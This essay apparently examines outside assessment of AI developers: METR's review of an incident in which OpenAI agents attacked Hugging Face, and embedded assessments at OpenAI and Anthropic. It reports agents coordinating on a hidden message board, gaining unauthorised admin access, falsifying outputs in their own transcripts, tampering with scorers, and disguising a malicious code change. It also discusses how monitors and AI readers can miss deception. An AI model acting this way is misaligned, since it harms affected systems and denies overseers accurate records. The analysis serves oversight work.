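OpenAI chose the dates, telling the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators could not check whether 26 June was the first time. Nearly all of their transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and Forlini gives 7 to 13 July as the whole period OpenAI asked them to examine.

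The only transcript the investigators saw from before 6 July showed agents already using a message board, and OpenAI says the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July. The answer to question 3 therefore covers neither the start nor the end of the events.

When a developer uses its own account of an incident to choose which dates an assessor can examine, the assessor cannot fully test that account using only those dates. The assessor could ask for a small random sample from outside the window. If 30 transcripts from May showed no use of a message board, the upper bound on the share of runs that used one would be about 10%. If several showed it, the assessor would have a concrete reason to ask for more dates.

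### Finding out what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, and later about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. The investigators could not tell from these transcripts how many other agents had taken part.

On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI later found six of the 15, then ran a larger test that put the share at roughly 30%. The investigators warned in their draft that they might be missing important events.

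OpenAI then invited the investigators back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI told them its search rule, a simple one designed to find every agent that had used the board in the main period. The investigators drew another 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They matched six more to an agent in the set, which left one unexplained. With one miss in 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents is about 4.7%. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

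This check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records. The random draw prevented anyone from choosing the messages that were easiest to trace, and it serves the same purpose in a check of a company's written claims. An assessor can use this design wherever two systems record the same events, for instance by drawing random alerts from a monitoring log and asking for the matching agent runs.

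The fuller data also changed the answer to question 5. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the outputs recorded in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they found looked like a small test, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

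An assessor investigating agents should ask for at least one record that the agents could not alter. The message board may not have been such a record, because by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained access that probably allowed them to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board significantly.

### Using OpenAI's models to read the evidence

The transcripts contain about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to Semafor. Three people reading ten hours a day at 250 words a minute would finish about 2.7 million words in six days, or 27 novels of 100,000 words each. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and select passages for them to inspect.

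They searched the full set of transcripts 12 times for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. OpenAI limited the speed of these searches, raising the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, reading them all 12 times would take 13 hours at the lower limit and 78 minutes at the higher one. For an investigation lasting a few days, a higher rate limit can be as useful as another day on site.

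But the AI readers made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended heavily on the instructions. A classifier given a narrow definition found clear interest in tampering with transcripts in at least 20% of agents. Looser definitions that also covered some tampering with the scorer gave around 50%. The readers wrote well over 1,000 pages, too much for three people to check thoroughly.

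Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have overstated how serious the act was, since the other agents had approved it.

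METR found no specific evidence that either reader had deliberately understated the deception. But Sol had taken part in the incident, and the investigators concede that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. This weakens some findings more than others. The search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten results, which people can check by hand, and only three to six held up. But the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends on the transcripts in which Sol reported nothing, and people can't easily check those.

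A second reader can help to estimate how much the first one missed. Suppose one model finds 96 altered transcripts, another finds 80, and 64 appear on both lists. If their errors are independent, the estimated total is

96 × 80 / 64 = 120

Together the two models have found 112 cases, so about eight remain. Two models from the same developer may overlook the same cases, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Using a model from another company would be better, if the developer permits it. The investigators could also read a few randomly chosen transcripts themselves before seeing the model's summaries, then compare the two.

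METR expects that a competent human given enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. It also says an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. That seems right, but an assessor who relies on AI readers should report how often people checked their findings. The assessor should also treat an AI reader's claim that something was absent more cautiously than an example that a person has read.

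### Whether the scope was too narrow

Critics objected that OpenAI had excluded the most important questions. The investigators could not ask whether the incident belonged to a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or what the agents would have done under slightly different conditions. OpenAI also controlled the dates, the data and the redactions, and METR needs the company's goodwill to take part in the next investigation. Some critics therefore refused to call the inquiry independent. One argued that when the investigators saw that the agents' coordination had begun before the main period, they should have asked to examine earlier dates and withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

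The argument for going ahead is that a narrow inquiry can be quick. The Decoder reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and proposed narrower first inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. This inquiry produced a 91-page report four weeks after the agreement. According to Platformer, OpenAI gave outsiders access voluntarily, so the investigators could not have insisted on better terms.

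The investigation also supplied facts that other outsiders did not have. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in its own systems, but it could not read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI published its report on the same day as METR's, but Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt and all of the agents' actual messages. If the investigators had withdrawn, the public might still believe that the agents were mainly trying to steal answers.

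The investigators were right to accept the terms, but the answers have limited use, as the critics argue. Another developer can use them to decide whether to remove impossible tasks from its tests or look for unsanctioned communication between its agents. They are weak evidence of whether OpenAI's next model would behave the same way. The July transcripts would look the same whether or not the company's later fixes worked, so their likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1.

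A narrow inquiry could also do harm if a developer treats it as a substitute for a wider one. An assessor can guard against this by asking that the original agreement include a second stage, with a date by which the developer will either provide the model and training records or explain publicly why it won't. The training questions would suit an embedded assessment lasting several weeks.

The investigators could have asked the question about warnings without waiting for that. OpenAI could have answered questions 1 and 2 largely in writing, leaving the investigators to check its answers against the transcripts. In return for adding question 7, the investigators could have requested one more question of their own, asking which alerts staff received before 7 July, who read them, and why the tests continued.

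## Assessors working inside AI companies

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and could not ask how the company trained its models. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company for weeks or months with some of the resources its own staff use. Anthropic promised this first, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". METR finished eleven weeks of work at Anthropic at the end of October, and OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in November.

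Someone still has to decide what to ask, even when assessors have months of access. In one of the OpenAI pilots, Apollo tests four claims that a developer would want to make about its models. In another, METR sets its own priorities within a training run that OpenAI selected.

### What tests before release cannot reach

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a final checkpoint shortly before release is not enough. First, a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether the company monitors every place where staff use the model. Third, the model may recognize that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

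Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release test would have examined it. But an embedded assessor would have noticed the attack only by looking at the agents' test runs during the weeks it took place, and could have spent four months inside the company looking at the wrong records.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire studies the internals of models and will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good choices but thinks Goodfire's part looks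 a lot like contract work.

### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research has narrowed its subject to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the mechanisms that control them. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine the same four areas. The table gives the claims as OpenAI announced them and the evidence each would need.

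| Claim | What would refute it | What it would take to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks in which subversion earned higher rewards | A search of the training records wide enough to find such tasks |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | One test in which the model subverts its developer | Tests that are known to work on a subversive model |
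| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One verified attempt | Records of nearly all internal use, and a monitor that would notice an attempt |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Subversion that left no trace in the model's reasoning | Known cases of subversion, to measure how many the reasoning reveals |

Stating the claims first lets the developer and the assessor agree on what would count as a failure and how the developer would respond. If Apollo found tasks that rewarded subversion, OpenAI could remove them and repeat the training. The approach also fits how developers already think of outside testing, as in OpenAI's 2025 definition of third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety measures or add evidence about them.

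The claims depend on one another. The absence of observed subversion during internal use is reassuring only if someone would have noticed it. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a model has attempted subversion inside the company at 20%, then learns that the monitors have produced no confirmed alarms. If the monitors would catch 90% of models that try, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would catch only 10%, it falls to about 18%. An assessor should therefore test the fourth claim before spending much time on the third.

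The third claim is also too strong for any sample to support. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and found no attempt, the upper bound on the rate would still be about 0.1%. A claim of "never" would need something closer to the continuous monitoring at the top of Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance levels than to a four-month pilot. Apollo could test a weaker claim, such as "fewer than one session in 1,000 on the company's coding tools since August".

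### Letting the assessor set priorities

OpenAI's plan for METR starts with a body of evidence rather than a list of claims. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the run, read training and testing transcripts, and see what the monitors recorded. Within those limits, METR decides what to search for, analyses what it finds and designs further experiments.

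Working inside a company suits a search for problems that nobody has listed. Suppose that testing a list of claims finds 80% of the problems the list covers and none of the others. Suppose also that an assessor who starts with a broad search finds leads on 70% of all problems and has time to confirm 80% of those leads. The broad search then finds 56% of all problems, and testing the list finds more only if the list covers over 70% of the problems in the training run. That much coverage may be a safe assumption for a minor update to a familiar model, but it is a poor one for the largest training run a company has ever done.

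A free search is harder to interpret when it finds nothing. If METR reports no serious misbehaviour, readers will need to know which behaviours it looked for, how it looked, and how often its searches find a real problem. An assessor who runs dozens of searches will also find some oddities by chance. METR could address both problems by logging every search, including those that found nothing, and by checking each suspicion on transcripts that the search had not used.

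METR's freedom was also limited to the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI chose the largest run, which is a better selection rule than most because the company cannot easily manipulate it to steer an assessor away from a troublesome run. However, a model could still have learned a dangerous behavior in a smaller run.

Assessors can combine the two approaches. Apollo could keep one of its six people free to follow up anything that looks strange, and METR could finish its search by writing down a few claims about the run for someone else to test.

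### Whether anyone can verify such claims yet

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, objects to the language of claim-led audits because she believes the science is too immature to talk of verifying claims about a model's safety. She argues that the evidence should therefore be public.

The objection has force because verification implies a known method that competent people would apply in the same way. Financial auditors have one for checking a bank balance, but nobody has a comparable method for showing that training did not encourage subversion. Two careful teams could read the same records and disagree, so one team's verdict is a poor substitute for the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers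 at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

The case for auditing claim by claim is that decisions can't wait for the science to mature. A developer will start its next training run whether or not there is an agreed method, and someone has to judge whether its reasons for going ahead are sound. Publishing all the training records also isn't an option, because they contain trade secrets and some describe dangerous abilities in detail. An assessor who can read them privately and test a specific claim can tell the public more than it would otherwise know.

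Much of the disagreement concerns reassuring results. An immature science can refute a claim much more easily than it can confirm one, because a single verified attempt at subversion disproves the claim that a system never attempts it. An assessor can therefore publish which tests a claim survived, how likely those tests were to expose a false claim, and which questions remain open, without calling the claim verified. Cotra's demand for public evidence then applies most strongly where the assessor wants to reassure readers.

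### The dispute over Apollo's scope

The pilot with Apollo led to a dispute over its scope within three weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking.

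Both statements could be accurate, because Meinke described the full scope and Chen described the initial access. OpenAI had announced from the start that Apollo would work in two stages. But the announcement promised that the first stage would include several public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. Access to one part of one model's training would be much less than that. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, reached the same conclusion in a memo and judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

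EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended the company's record to Axios, saying it had acted on safety and not merely talked about it. The talks were still under way on 5 December.

Apollo's first claim most clearly illustrates the effect of a narrower scope. Suppose there is a 20% chance that training encouraged subversion, that any such fault lies in exactly one of five parts of the training, and that Apollo would find it 80% of the time if it examined the right part. If Apollo examines all five parts and finds nothing, the chance of a fault drops to about 5%. If it examines only one part, chosen without regard to risk, and finds nothing, the chance drops to about 17%. Apollo also could not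 learn from training records whether models had attempted subversion during internal use.

A written scope can prevent some of this. For every claim, the assessor and the developer can list the models, dates and records the assessor will see, and agree that the assessor will drop any claim whose records it does not receive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another protection. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise them with the committee directly.

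### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic covered only how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

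METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate in the earlier period.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
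|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval for the main estimate excludes 1.4, the figure METR obtained when it included other developers' models. A reader who saw only the interval would therefore be too confident that the pace had risen by at least half. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

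Rising scores do not show whether a company sped up because of AI or for other reasons, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR needed the internal data to separate these causes. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and described the guess as very uncertain. If the pace had doubled and the 80% is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

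News reports repeated the headline figure but left out some of the accompanying detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. An assessor who expects wide coverage could put the range in the first sentence, for example "between 1.3 and 3 times as fast, most likely about 2".

### The same access used to test a claim

METR also used its time at Anthropic to check how the company's August risk report had assessed the danger from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

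The public and private versions of the risk report differed in emphasis. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

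A reviewer who saw only the private report could have caught this difference in wording by comparing the estimates in the two versions, but could not have judged whether the figures behind the 1.97 were sound. METR had extensive other internal data for judging that. An assessor who can obtain only a company's private report should therefore ask whether the public version describes it fairly, and let someone with deeper access judge whether the report is right.

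### Conclusions without their evidence

METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic, but reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors speed up. Under the terms it had negotiated, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

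Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss. The best evidence of how a company speeds up its research is also what a competitor would most like to copy, and anyone worried about a race between developers should not want those methods shared. But this means that redaction most affects questions about research acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also concluded it had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. That is among the most consequential statements in the assessment, and readers who cannot see the evidence have to decide how far to trust METR.

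A reader's trust in the assessor limits how much they can learn from a redacted report. Suppose a reader thinks METR would report a doubling 90% of the time if the pace had doubled and 20% of the time if it had not. METR's report of a doubling then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which would move the reader from 50% to 82% confidence that the pace had doubled. If the hidden evidence had a likelihood ratio of 50, seeing it would have moved them to 98%. Stronger hidden evidence helps this reader only if it makes METR less likely to be wrong.

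Companies and assessors have agreed on different terms for what they withhold.

| Assessment | What the company can keep out | What the assessor can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
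| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Whether restrictions had a real effect on its conclusions |

The strictest rule is in the last row. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. The public will therefore learn nothing from the report about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so the work on the internal model could still change what OpenAI does. An assessor under such terms should use released models to study the questions it wants to answer publicly.

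Apollo's ban on removing unfavourable findings is valuable, but a company that wants to hide a finding can often find something confidential in the evidence for it. An assessor could ask that a second outsider be allowed to read the full text and publish one sentence on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The developer would need one more confidentiality agreement but would reveal no additional secrets. A second reader from the same organisation as the assessor would add little, because colleagues tend to share blind spots.

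Before starting work, an assessor can also ask the developer which kinds of evidence it expects to withhold, then rank the questions again with those redactions in mind. If two questions are equally useful to a decision that regulators or customers will make, the assessor should prefer the one whose evidence they can publish. For example, the public account included METR's estimate from benchmark scores, with its intervals and alternatives, so outsiders can argue about it.

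The date of publication matters too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that others could exploit, but there is less reason for one when the finding concerns a past training run or a decision by managers. The EU Code's limit of 30 business days for assessors of released models could be a starting point for both kinds of finding, with a shorter limit for findings that nobody could misuse.

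### What employees can tell an assessor

Interviews drew more criticism than any other part of the OpenAI pilots. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

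Von Arx's main point was that employees tell assessors what they are missing. How well that works depends partly on who picks the employees. Suppose 10 of 200 researchers know about a problem and the assessor can interview 20. If the assessor draws the names at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one interviewee knows. If the company picks the names and would prefer to keep the problem hidden, the chance may be close to zero. A developer with nothing to hide loses little by letting the assessor draw half of the names, and it can still exclude people for stated reasons such as security.

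Assessors also may not be able to use what they learn in conversations. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. It therefore makes sense to use interviews to find records. If an engineer mentions that a training task was withdrawn in August after odd results, the assessor can request that month's change log and cite it.

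The requirement to involve OpenAI probably does more harm than it appears to, because an employee with a worry may not raise it at all if the company will hear of the conversation. Companies have legitimate reasons to control who discusses trade secrets with outsiders, but they could address those concerns by having the assessor sign the same confidentiality terms as staff and by letting any employee discuss a short list of safety topics with the assessor without notifying the company.

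An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if no sale follows. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

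### Auditors by the end of December

OpenAI says its pilots help fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge from earlier that month. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

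An auditor who signs in December will agree to a scope before knowing what standards the company has to meet. The company will probably draft the first version of that scope, and it may prefer claims it already knows it can support. The auditor could ask for a clause that reopens the list of questions in February, once the standards exist, and save some of the budget until then.
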